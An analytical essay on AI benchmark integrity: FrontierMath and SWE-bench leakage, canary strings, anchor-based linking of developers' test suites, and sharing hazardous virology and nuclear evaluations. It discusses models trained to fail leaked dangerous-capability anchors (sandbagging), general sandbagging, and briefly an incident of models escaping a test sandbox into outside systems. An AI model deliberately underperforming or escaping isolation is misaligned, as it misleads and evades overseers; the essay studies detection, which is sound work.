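Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing FrontierMath in November and received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch then disclosed the partnership,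 but did not explain until later that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them.

OpenAI also agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to a reply from Epoch in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion. One commenter urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. A written agreement would have been easier to enforce, but Epoch would still have needed access to OpenAI's training data to check whether OpenAI had complied.

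Epoch held some material back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the numbers for the private problems, which Epoch divides into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4:

| Set | OpenAI has problem and solution | OpenAI has problem only | Epoch withholds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 | 0 | 20 |

If a custodian withholds only the solutions, a developer can't train on the official answers. The developer could still work out its own answers or, in a dangerous capability evaluation, train its model to refuse the questions. The custodian would therefore have to withhold the anchor tasks too.

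OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of FrontierMath when Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026. In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a public benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August, so there were no answers to leak at the start. But unsolved problems would make poor anchors, because most models would fail them all and each published solution would spoil a task.

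### Exposed and held-out problems

Epoch AI compared how OpenAI's models did on FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on held-out problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model and set | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

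Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences between exposed and unexposed problems was statistically significant. If the models had memorised solutions, they should have done better on the exposed problems, but in Tier 4 both did much worse on them.

However, these comparisons cannot rule out a moderate leak. The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier than the other 28, which could hide some benefit from exposure. In Tiers 1–3, the ten-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, because the held-out group has only 53 problems. The true gap could be anywhere from 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the exposed ones.

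Results from models whose developers had no access to the problems would make the Tier 4 comparison more informative. If those models also did much better on the held-out problems, the held-out problems are probably easier. If they did equally well on both sets, OpenAI's models would be unusually weak on the problems OpenAI could see. That would be strange on a mathematics benchmark, but worrying on a test where the developer prefers low scores.

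### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the programming benchmark of the same name "Flawed". Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks gives a model the code of an open-source Python project and a description of a problem that the project's programmers once fixed. Hidden tests then check the model's fix.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software developers had checked tasks from a larger, older set for faults. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connects the benchmark to the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. In that framework, the ability to complete programming tasks without human help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. AI developers also used the benchmark to advertise their models, so a high score could help promote a model while also being a sign of risk.

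In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that OpenAI would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. One reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add. Even if every unaudited task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. Epoch had earlier estimated 5–10%.

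The other reason was leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by six points in the previous six months, so a leak of that size could be mistaken for six months of progress.

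OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to bring out remembered details. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI published examples rather than a count for each model, so the results do not show how much leakage raised any model's score.

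The two faults made each other worse. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions rejects good work from a model that hasn't seen the original fix, but a model that remembers the fix can pass.

### How a secret anchor could leak

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five routes to contamination. Keeping a test private blocks only one, training on the test itself. A model may also have trained on the task's source material, on later news that reveals the answer, or on many tasks with the same pattern, or it may find the answer during the test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one secret FrontierMath problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

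The text of a secret anchor could escape in several ways:

- **Logs of test runs.** Transcripts contain the tasks and often correct solutions. Staff may copy them to investigate a fault, or a company may later collect them as training data.
- **Prompts sent through an interface.** A custodian who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the developer every task. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so even the held-out Tier 4 problems passed through OpenAI's systems.
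- **Contractors.** Outside experts who write, check or grade tasks may work for several AI companies. Checking SWE-bench Verified took 93 software developers.
- **Reports.** A sample task or a quotation from a model's reasoning can reveal an answer. OpenAI's own statement on SWE-bench Verified prints several tasks with their fixes.
- **Reuse in training.** A developer may train a model on the tasks to improve its score, or use hazardous tasks as examples of requests to refuse.

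Closing these routes can make testing harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. The model did equally well there on public benchmarks, but the service failed so often that Epoch tested the model on only 100 randomly chosen problems from Tiers 1–3, which made the score less precise.

Preventing a model from finding answers during a run takes separate precautions. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch blocks internet access and deletes the project's history after the date of each reported problem, because that history contains the human fix. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which isolation failed, and models escaped the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems. Because such a failure affects a particular run, a custodian would need to check every run's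 records, not just certify the block once.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If they miss one, the model may later reproduce the string, which is evidence that it trained on a marked document. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022.

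Removing tasks from training data depends entirely on the developer's cooperation. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings do not help against a developer who wants to train on the test. Even a well-meaning developer may use another method. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce the BIG-bench string, and that Google searches its training data for the benchmark questions rather than the string. This search can catch copies that have lost their string, but a custodian would have to give the developer the secret questions.

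Testing whether a model can reproduce the string also has limits. A model may have learnt the string from an article about the benchmark without seeing any tasks, or it may fail to reproduce the string despite having trained on copies of the tasks from which somebody removed it.

Remembered task text is weaker evidence than a remembered string, because a model can sometimes guess ordinary text but could hardly guess a long random string. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers took passages that a model could complete, removed them from its training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, often because similar passages remained or the text followed a simple pattern.

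*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, puts the same string in its public files and its unpublished tasks, so a model that reproduces the string may have seen only the public files. A custodian could instead put a different string in each developer's copy of the anchors, which would also show whose copy had leaked. The string should be in the stored files and logs but not in the text the model sees, because there it would identify the task as a test.

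Outsiders usually can't search the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that developers had published enough for others to judge the overlap between training and test data for only nine of 30 language models.

### What a leaked anchor does to the link

In the first worked example, Model A solves 60% of the anchors, Model B solves 40%, and each solves 50% of its own developer's suite. A is 0.81 logits more capable than B, and its developer's suite is harder than B's by the same amount.

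Now suppose that B's developer obtains the anchors and trains B to fail or refuse half of those it could solve. B's score on the anchors falls to 20%, while its score on its own suite stays at 50%:

ln(0.2 / 0.8) − ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −1.386 + 0.405 = −0.98

B now looks about one logit less capable than it is. Since B still solves half of its own suite, the suite also looks about one logit easier. A's apparent lead grows from 0.81 to 1.79 logits.

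B's developer benefits because its model looks less dangerous and its safety threshold looks stricter. If the developer adds safeguards once a model solves 50% of its suite, an analyst will think the safeguards begin at a capability level one logit lower than they do.

Memorised answers push the estimates the other way:

| What happens to the anchors | B's score | Error in B's ability and its suite's difficulty | A's apparent lead |
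|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 40% | 0 | 0.81 |
| B fails half of those it could solve | 20% | −0.98 | 1.79 |
| B memorises a tenth of the block | 46% | +0.25 | 0.57 |
| B memorises a third of the block | 60% | +0.81 | 0 |

The two effects can also cancel. If B memorised a third of the block and then failed a third of the anchors it could solve, it would score 40%, the same as if nothing had leaked.

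The way analysts score refusals determines whether they underestimate or overestimate a model's ability. Suppose B refuses a random half of the anchors and solves 40% of the rest. It scores 20% if refusals count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 40% if analysts exclude them. Excluding refusals gives the right score here only because they are unrelated to difficulty. It would not correct the score if B pretended to try and gave wrong answers.

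### Why incentives differ from those in school exams

A custodian has to look for unexpected falls in scores as well as gains, whereas school examiners look mainly for suspicious gains. A developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation, but it still wants high scores on programming benchmarks that attract customers. In cybersecurity, it may have reasons to want either, since the same skills help defenders and attackers.

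Developers also have more control over their models than teachers have over their pupils. A teacher who obtains an exam can coach pupils, but a developer can repeatedly retrain its model and test it on the leaked anchors until it gets the score it wants. The developer can then test a different version from the one it releases.

A fall can occur without cheating. If the requests a safety team uses to teach refusal happen to include hazardous anchors, the model may refuse those anchors more often than similar requests. The training would make the model somewhat safer and the link less accurate, without anyone intending to affect the test.

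### Finding anchors that have shifted

Analysts could look for a leak by comparing B's results across anchors. Suppose many clean models have established how difficult each anchor is, and B then attempts each one ten times. If task-by-model interaction is 0.88 logits, as estimated earlier, B's result on a single anchor will differ from the prediction with a standard deviation of about 1.1 logits, even without a leak. Analysts could flag any anchor where the difference exceeds two standard deviations, or 2.2 logits.

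If memorising an anchor's answer raises B's solve rate from 40% to 95%, the shift is 3.3 logits and would probably stand out. A fall from 40% to 20% on a single anchor would usually go unnoticed. Even in a clean block of 20, about one anchor would be flagged by chance, so a flag is only a reason to investigate.

To detect leaks more sensitively, a custodian could borrow from SWE-bench Verified and include a few tasks that a model can pass only if it has seen the solution, such as tasks that require an arbitrary name not given in the prompt. Passing one would be strong evidence of a leak, as it was when GPT-5.2 passed 31 nearly impossible tasks. The custodian would leave these tasks out of the link. The tasks would not reveal whether a developer had trained its model to fail.

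A fresh twin is a new task with different details that requires the same skill at the same difficulty. If B solves 20% of the anchors but 40% of their twins, something has probably affected the originals. That gap is 0.98 logits, well above the 95% margin of about 0.45 logits expected from chance alone with 20 pairs and ten runs of each task. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding how to alter the tasks before scoring any of them, so that nobody can choose alterations to get a convenient result.

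Twins are difficult to write well. If a twin is too similar to the original, B may use the method it memorised for the original, or refuse both. If the twin is too different, it may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to leakage. The custodian could check whether the two are equally difficult by running both on models that have seen neither.

The custodian can also keep a reserve block, a set of comparable anchors that it has never sent out. FrontierMath's 20 fully withheld Tier 4 problems are close to this, although Epoch had already run them on OpenAI's models. Because the blocks may differ in difficulty, the custodian should give both blocks to both A and B and check whether A's lead changes between them. With 20 anchors in each block and ten runs of each anchor, the margin of error is about 0.95 logits, so even a shift of 0.98 would be barely detectable. With 80 anchors in each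 block, the margin falls to about 0.48. Neither test would detect memorisation of a tenth of the block.

Once a custodian runs a reserve block of tasks on the developer's servers, the developer has the text and the block is no longer secret. The custodian could save the block until another check raises suspicion, or release a few tasks at a time and accept a larger margin of error.

### When all anchors shift together

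Comparing anchors with one another would not reveal a leak or context effect that affects them all equally. If B's success rate falls from 40% to 20% on every anchor, B looks less capable.

A leak that affects most of the block can be even more misleading. If B has memorised 15 of 20 anchors, the other five may look faulty, and an analyst who discards them will keep only the leaked anchors.

Evidence from outside the block can reveal a shared shift. After B is trained to fail, the link predicts that A will solve 86% of the tasks in B's suite, but A would actually solve about 69%. The two developers could find this discrepancy by exchanging some of their own tasks, though they would need to exchange enough to rule out chance.

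This check can also miss general sandbagging. If B recognises every task on a dangerous subject and fails half of those it could solve, whether they come from the anchors, their twins, the reserve or its developer's own suite, all the comparisons may agree. No choice of anchors can correct this, because the problem is not leakage.

### The case against secrecy

Secret tasks are hard for outsiders to check. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish each task, the testing conditions and the models' responses, because average scores hide faulty tasks. It presents a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 tasks, built to show that publishing this data is practical.

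FrontierMath supports their concern. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. Epoch had announced the benchmark 19 months earlier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version but the ranking of models stayed similar.

Faulty anchors can distort a link even when they don't change the ranking. Suppose 30% of the anchors are impossible to pass, and A and B solve 60% and 40% of the others. Their total scores are 42% and 28%, and an analyst who treats all the anchors as equally difficult will estimate A's lead at 0.62 logits instead of 0.81. Correcting the estimate requires identifying and removing the impossible tasks.

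Publishing a benchmark does not guarantee that anyone will check its tasks for errors. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI announced the results of its audit. OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. These audits depended more on many hours of expert work than on public access, and a custodian could pay for the same work in private.

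AI models now make such audits cheaper. An AI-assisted review found the errors in FrontierMath, and AI agents helped OpenAI examine SWE-bench Pro. A custodian would have to run the reviewing model on its own computers, because sending the anchors to a commercial service would add another way for them to leak.

Private audits still exclude critics whom the custodian did not choose. Outsiders can examine public tasks, as METR, an independent evaluation group, did in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR asked four programmers who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified to judge solutions that had passed the automatic tests, and they found that many were not good enough to add to the projects. OpenAI's audit was mainly about the opposite error, tests that reject good work.

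A custodian could recover some of this outside scrutiny by publishing results for each numbered anchor without its content. Outsiders could then spot a task that weak models pass and strong models fail, though they could not tell why. The custodian could also publish anchors after retiring them, so that critics could check old links and the quality of its work. If it kept the models' original responses, it could correct past scores. In January 2026, Epoch regraded stored answers to one faulty FrontierMath problem without running the models again. The custodian's stored responses would need the same protection as the tasks.

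Publishing retired anchors works for ordinary mathematics and programming. But a hazardous biology task may remain dangerous long after its last use, so outside reviewers would have to examine it under the custodian's security rules.

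## Sharing hazardous tasks: the Virology Capabilities Test and government-held nuclear questions

SecureBio lets some AI developers run its biology questions on their own computers. US nuclear officials keep their knowledge classified and do their own testing of the models. Only SecureBio's approach has produced scores that outsiders can compare, and those comparisons still require care.

### How SecureBio wrote its virology test

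Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) describes a problem in a virology experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. Of these, 221 contain an image.

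To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas they considered their strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. Each reference answer represents the agreement of a few virologists, so SecureBio concluded that individual experts often miss what a small group would agree on. OpenAI's o3 matched that consensus much more often, scoring 43.8% and beating 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered.

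SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key. If the key is wrong on some of them, a more capable model could get a lower score.

VCT scores have kept rising. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The gain from o3 to Astra is about 0.56 logits. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher describes many biology tests as nearly saturated, but VCT still leaves the best models plenty of room to improve.

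### Who gets the questions

Under its published rules, SecureBio keeps a holdout set that it does not share with anyone. It compares models' scores on this set with their scores on its other questions, which could reveal a leak. Companies may not train on any of the material. When SecureBio runs a private test for a company, it keeps the answers and reports only overall scores, so the company cannot work on particular questions. It can also change or refuse a test if protections against misuse seem inadequate.

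Some companies receive the actual questions. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company ran VCT and three other SecureBio knowledge tests on Beam, its first open-weight model. One of them, World-Class Biology, requires written answers. Three AI models graded Beam's answers against experts' explanations and rubrics, so Reflection AI must have had the reference answers as well as the questions.

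Once a company has both, SecureBio relies on the contract and its holdout checks to prevent training on the test. SecureBio says its procedures prevent harmful misuse even if a company breaks the contract. One likely reason is that VCT covers standard techniques that scientists use every day and excludes some virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

### The same test in several reports

Epoch AI lists VCT among the three most common biology benchmarks in AI developers' reports. It also considers benchmarks the only type of biological risk evaluation that readers can easily compare across companies. Benchmarks are certainly easier to compare than expert interviews or laboratory trials, but reports on VCT still differ in important ways:

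| Tester and model | Questions | Refusals | Human comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | All 322, with images | None occurred | 22.1%, experts' average | 52.0% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | All 322, with images | Reported two ways | 31%, experts' 80th percentile | 55.78% or 63.11% |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 107 of 279, text only | Counted as wrong | 21.1%, experts on the text-only questions | 52% |

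GPT-5.5 and Beam have the same score, but on different questions. Reflection AI tested Beam on a 279-question version of VCT that SecureBio released in July 2026, leaving out the 172 questions that need images. Human experts found the text-only questions about as hard as the original full set. A model that reads images poorly would find the full set harder, so Beam's score on the full test could be quite different.

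OpenAI was still using the 322-question version in September. If SecureBio had already switched to the new version when it tested Astra, that could help explain why its result differs from OpenAI's.

The scoring of refusals affects the result more than several months of progress does. Counting Astra's refusals as successes raises its result by 0.30 logits, while the gain from GPT-5.5 to Astra in SecureBio's own tests was 0.23.

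Refusals are an even bigger problem on more hazardous questions. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work on pathogens that could be misused as weapons. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of its questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but those may have been the easier ones. A refusal also doesn't always mean the model withheld the answer. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a protein-design task and then suggested an alternative that solved much of it.

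Tools and software differ too. SecureBio used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for the main results in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, but it also reports a VCT score of about 54% without Codex. Reflection AI allowed no tools. It also found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which made its software treat their answers as missing. Reflection AI corrected this, but a developer that missed the problem would have underestimated those models.

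Anthropic also reports VCT scores. *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, lists 57.4% for that model and 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had taken the test in the same way, Mythos Preview would be 0.22 logits ahead.

### How close VCT comes to an anchor block

VCT is long enough to be a good anchor block. If task-by-model interaction is 0.88 logits, as in the agentic data, and two models each answer all 322 questions ten times, the 95% margin of error for the gap between them is about 0.17 logits. That is small enough to detect a lead like Mythos Preview's. Reflection AI's 107 questions with three runs give a margin of about 0.39 logits. Beam was 0.18 logits behind the best of the 13 open-weight models in that comparison, which is within the margin, so their order is uncertain.

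The questions are also suitably difficult for today's best models, and several developers already use them. But developers have not agreed on a version, a subset, a set-up or a rule for refusals, and they publish total scores instead of results on each question.

SecureBio avoids part of this problem by running many models itself, and its public dashboard has results for models from nine companies. The dashboard is probably a better source for comparing models than the companies' own reports, but it does not link the companies' evaluation suites. To link them, each developer would have to run VCT with the same set-up as its own tasks and give SecureBio the results on each question.

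### How nuclear officials tested Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA began testing in April 2024 whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. It then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to last until February 2025. The tests were red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. Anthropic believed that nobody had ever used a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

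Anthropic and the NNSA both said the government had knowledge the company lacked. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, said federal agencies had unique expertise in evaluating certain risks. Wendin Smith of the NNSA called it a national security imperative to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks.

A presidential memorandum in October 2024 made such testing part of NNSA's job. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, NNSA leads the government's evaluations of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk. The department also helps coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats.

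Anthropic did not publish the findings of the pilot because they were too sensitive. Its reports on biology are far more detailed. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 has separate headings for at least ten biology evaluations, but only one heading for nuclear and radiological risks combined.

### What Anthropic received and passed on

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

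NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts modeled on examples from NNSA. It generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and sent the classifier's results to NNSA, which checked the labels.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that about three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts in all, only about 80 were benign, so the true rate of false alarms could still be almost 4%. In real use, the classifier did flag some conversations about events in the Middle East that Anthropic identified as harmless by reviewing groups of flagged conversations together.

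Anthropic thus learned which warning signs to look for and whether its labels matched NNSA's. Its public account does not describe the questions NNSA's experts asked or how well Claude answered them.

In 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In 2025 it said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. Other companies could then build similar classifiers in partnership with NNSA.

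A shared method for building classifiers helps other developers detect misuse, but it does not measure whether their models have more knowledge of nuclear weapons than Claude. NNSA could find out by testing every company's models on the same fixed questions. Red-teaming is less suitable for this comparison because experts change their questions in response to a model's output.

### Hazardous questions, answers and results

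A question can be hazardous on its own because it may describe a promising method or reveal which step experts find difficult. A custodian can remove the most dangerous questions, as SecureBio did, or restrict who may read them.

The answer is usually more dangerous than the question. VCT covers problems that virologists think people are most likely to get wrong without experienced guidance, so its answer key contains that guidance. Grading guides can reveal even more. The guides for World-Class Biology list what a good answer must contain and which scientific errors to look for.

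Models' responses, including refusals, need the same protection. When SecureBio published one of GPT-5.5's refusals, it blanked out the task's purpose and the tools the model had named, because the refusal contained several correct answers.

Results can be hazardous even if the questions and answers stay secret. A malicious user could use high scores to choose a model, which matters most for open-weight models, because users can retrain them to remove safeguards. Reflection AI ranks 13 such models on the human pathogen questions. The scores range only from 48.3% to 61%, so the ranking would barely help a malicious user. It would be riskier to publish that just one model could complete a dangerous task.

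In cybersecurity, a test result can also reveal a weakness in the target. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports on a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had said at a public hearing that the model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official later said it had found vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Neither account included technical details, but other countries could learn from both that the systems had weaknesses and that an AI model could find them quickly.

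In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers give sensitive results to a government instead of publishing them when full publication would be unsafe. They also note that UK AISI once published results for four models without naming the models.

To link two companies' suites, a custodian could publish only how far apart their thresholds are. This would not directly reveal which model is more capable, but readers could work it out if the companies also published their models' scores on their own suites.

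### Who sees the tasks and who sees the model

A custodian wants to protect its tasks, and a developer wants to protect its model. Four arrangements divide the exposure differently:

| Arrangement | Who can see the tasks | Who can see the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer holds the tasks | Custodian and developer | Developer | Reflection AI's run of VCT |
| The custodian uses an interface | Custodian, and developer through its servers | Developer, while the custodian sees responses | SecureBio's pre-release tests |
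| Both sides use sealed computing | Custodian | Developer | Secure enclaves, not yet ready for reliable use at scale |
| Harmless proxies replace the tasks | Potentially anyone | Developer | WMDP |

If the developer holds the tasks, it can run them exactly as it runs its own suite, which a link requires. But its staff can read the tasks, and the custodian must trust the developer's account of the run.

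Testing through an interface lets the custodian control the prompts and scoring without sharing the answers. But the developer's servers still receive the questions, including any from a holdout set, so the custodian would need the developer to agree not to record or read them.

In the nuclear case, NNSA kept the exercise secret by using the model in a classified environment. That protects the questions better, but the developer has to trust the government to protect its model. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that partnerships between national laboratories and AI companies spread sensitive data across more organisations, some with weaker security. NNSA (2026) has since set up a cloud system with Amazon Web Services for secret nuclear data, which it announced as part of a wider modernisation programme. Such a system might also be suitable for running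 classified anchors.

Sealed computing would protect both sides. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even its owner cannot read. The developer could load an encrypted model, the custodian could load encrypted tasks, and only the final score would come out. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such tools could allow deeper testing without exposing secrets. But they would have to become more efficient for large computations, and enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once.

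Sealing the responses would also make mistakes harder to find. In the joint tests by government institutes, staff found faults by reading the models' answers. A custodian using an enclave would first have to check the set-up on practice tasks that both sides could see. For agentic anchors, the enclave would also need to contain the tools, the simulated computers and the grader.

### How much access a custodian needs

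Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for outside evaluators:

- **AL1:** The evaluator can send prompts and read responses, but gets minimal information about the model.
- **AL2:** The evaluator also gets limited technical access, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and substantial information about the model.
- **AL3:** The evaluator has full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information.

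AL1 is enough to score a block of anchors if the developer supplies the right version of the model, which for hazardous tasks is usually one without safeguards. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders. The version intended for release refused outright, while the version without safeguards set a new high score. Testing only the release version would have shown that its safeguards worked on that task, but would not have measured the model's underlying capability.

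Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and that they described the versions vaguely. Anthropic, for example, reported results for a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it still refused.

With AL2, a custodian could see the probability the model gave each option on a multiple-choice anchor, so it would need fewer repeat runs. The reduction is smaller for models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning can lead to a different answer each time. With AL3, a custodian could train away refusals itself instead of relying on the developer.

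Giving evaluators more access increases the risk to the developer. An evaluator could misuse a model that lacks safeguards, or use its output probabilities to work out parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. The custodian of a shared block would work with several competing companies, so it would need strict rules to prevent this.

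Evaluators often have little time. UK AISI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. A custodian could run a block of short questions many times in a week, but might not have time to investigate an unexpected result.

### What harmless proxies cost

The best-known proxy is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its creators wrote questions about knowledge related to dangerous work and removed those too sensitive to publish. Because the questions are public, any developer can use them without going through a custodian.

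Some of the accompanying material is still restricted, including a collection of biology papers that researchers use to test ways of making a model forget hazardous knowledge. CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora* requires applicants to name their institutions and collaborators and to agree not to share the papers without permission.

A proxy can miss the ability it is meant to measure. SecureBio created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) because exam-style factual questions leave out much of what people need in a laboratory, such as the ability to interpret an ambiguous result.

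Reflection AI's results suggest that a harmless test can be a poor guide to hazardous capabilities. Its comparison includes SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory work. Beam came eighth of 13 models on that test, tied for third on VCT and came first on the human pathogen questions. Kimi K3 was 0.44 logits ahead of Beam in molecular biology but 0.06 behind on VCT. This 0.50-logit shift barely exceeds the margin of error, which is about 0.48 if task-by-model interaction is again 0.88. Refusals could account for some of the shift, because Reflection AI counted them as wrong answers and did not report them separately on these tests.

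A custodian could calibrate a proxy by running both the proxy and the real tasks on several models. This would correct any average difference in difficulty, but not a new model's particular strengths and weaknesses. In the agentic data, a model's level on one benchmark differed from its general level by a standard deviation of 0.52 logits. The difference between its levels on two benchmarks therefore has a standard deviation of 0.52 × √2, or 0.74. If the proxy and the real tasks differ by as much as those benchmarks, then after calibration on *m* models the error for the next model is:

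error = 0.74 × √(1 + 1/*m*)

With five models, the error is 0.81 logits, the same as the gap between Models A and B in the first worked example. The custodian cannot bring it below 0.74 by using more models. Proxies closer to the real tasks would reduce the error but would probably be more hazardous to share.

Safety training could increase the error. If a developer trains its model to forget or refuse hazardous material, the model may do badly on the real tasks but still do well on a harmless proxy. The proxy would then overestimate the risk from the model as released, although it might be a better guide to what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards.

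### What the law allows

US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret unless the government has declassified it. NNSA cannot simply give such material to a company, and a company that tried to write its own realistic questions could break the law. Anchors that depend on classified knowledge would therefore have to stay in an approved facility, with staff who have security clearance.

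Export controls can restrict who sees a task even when it is not classified. In the United States, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export, even within the same office. A developer with an international staff might have to withhold some anchors from some employees, and an American custodian might need a licence to send those anchors to a partner abroad.

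Governments can also restrict access to the model. Finley reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign custodian might be unable to test the model while such an order is in force.

Competition law limits what rival companies may tell each other and agree on. Sharing test questions for safety purposes seems less likely to cause legal problems than sharing the scores of unreleased models, which could reveal a company's commercial plans. An agreement to delay releasing models that score above a certain level would be riskier still. A custodian could reduce these risks by giving each company only its own results until the models were public.

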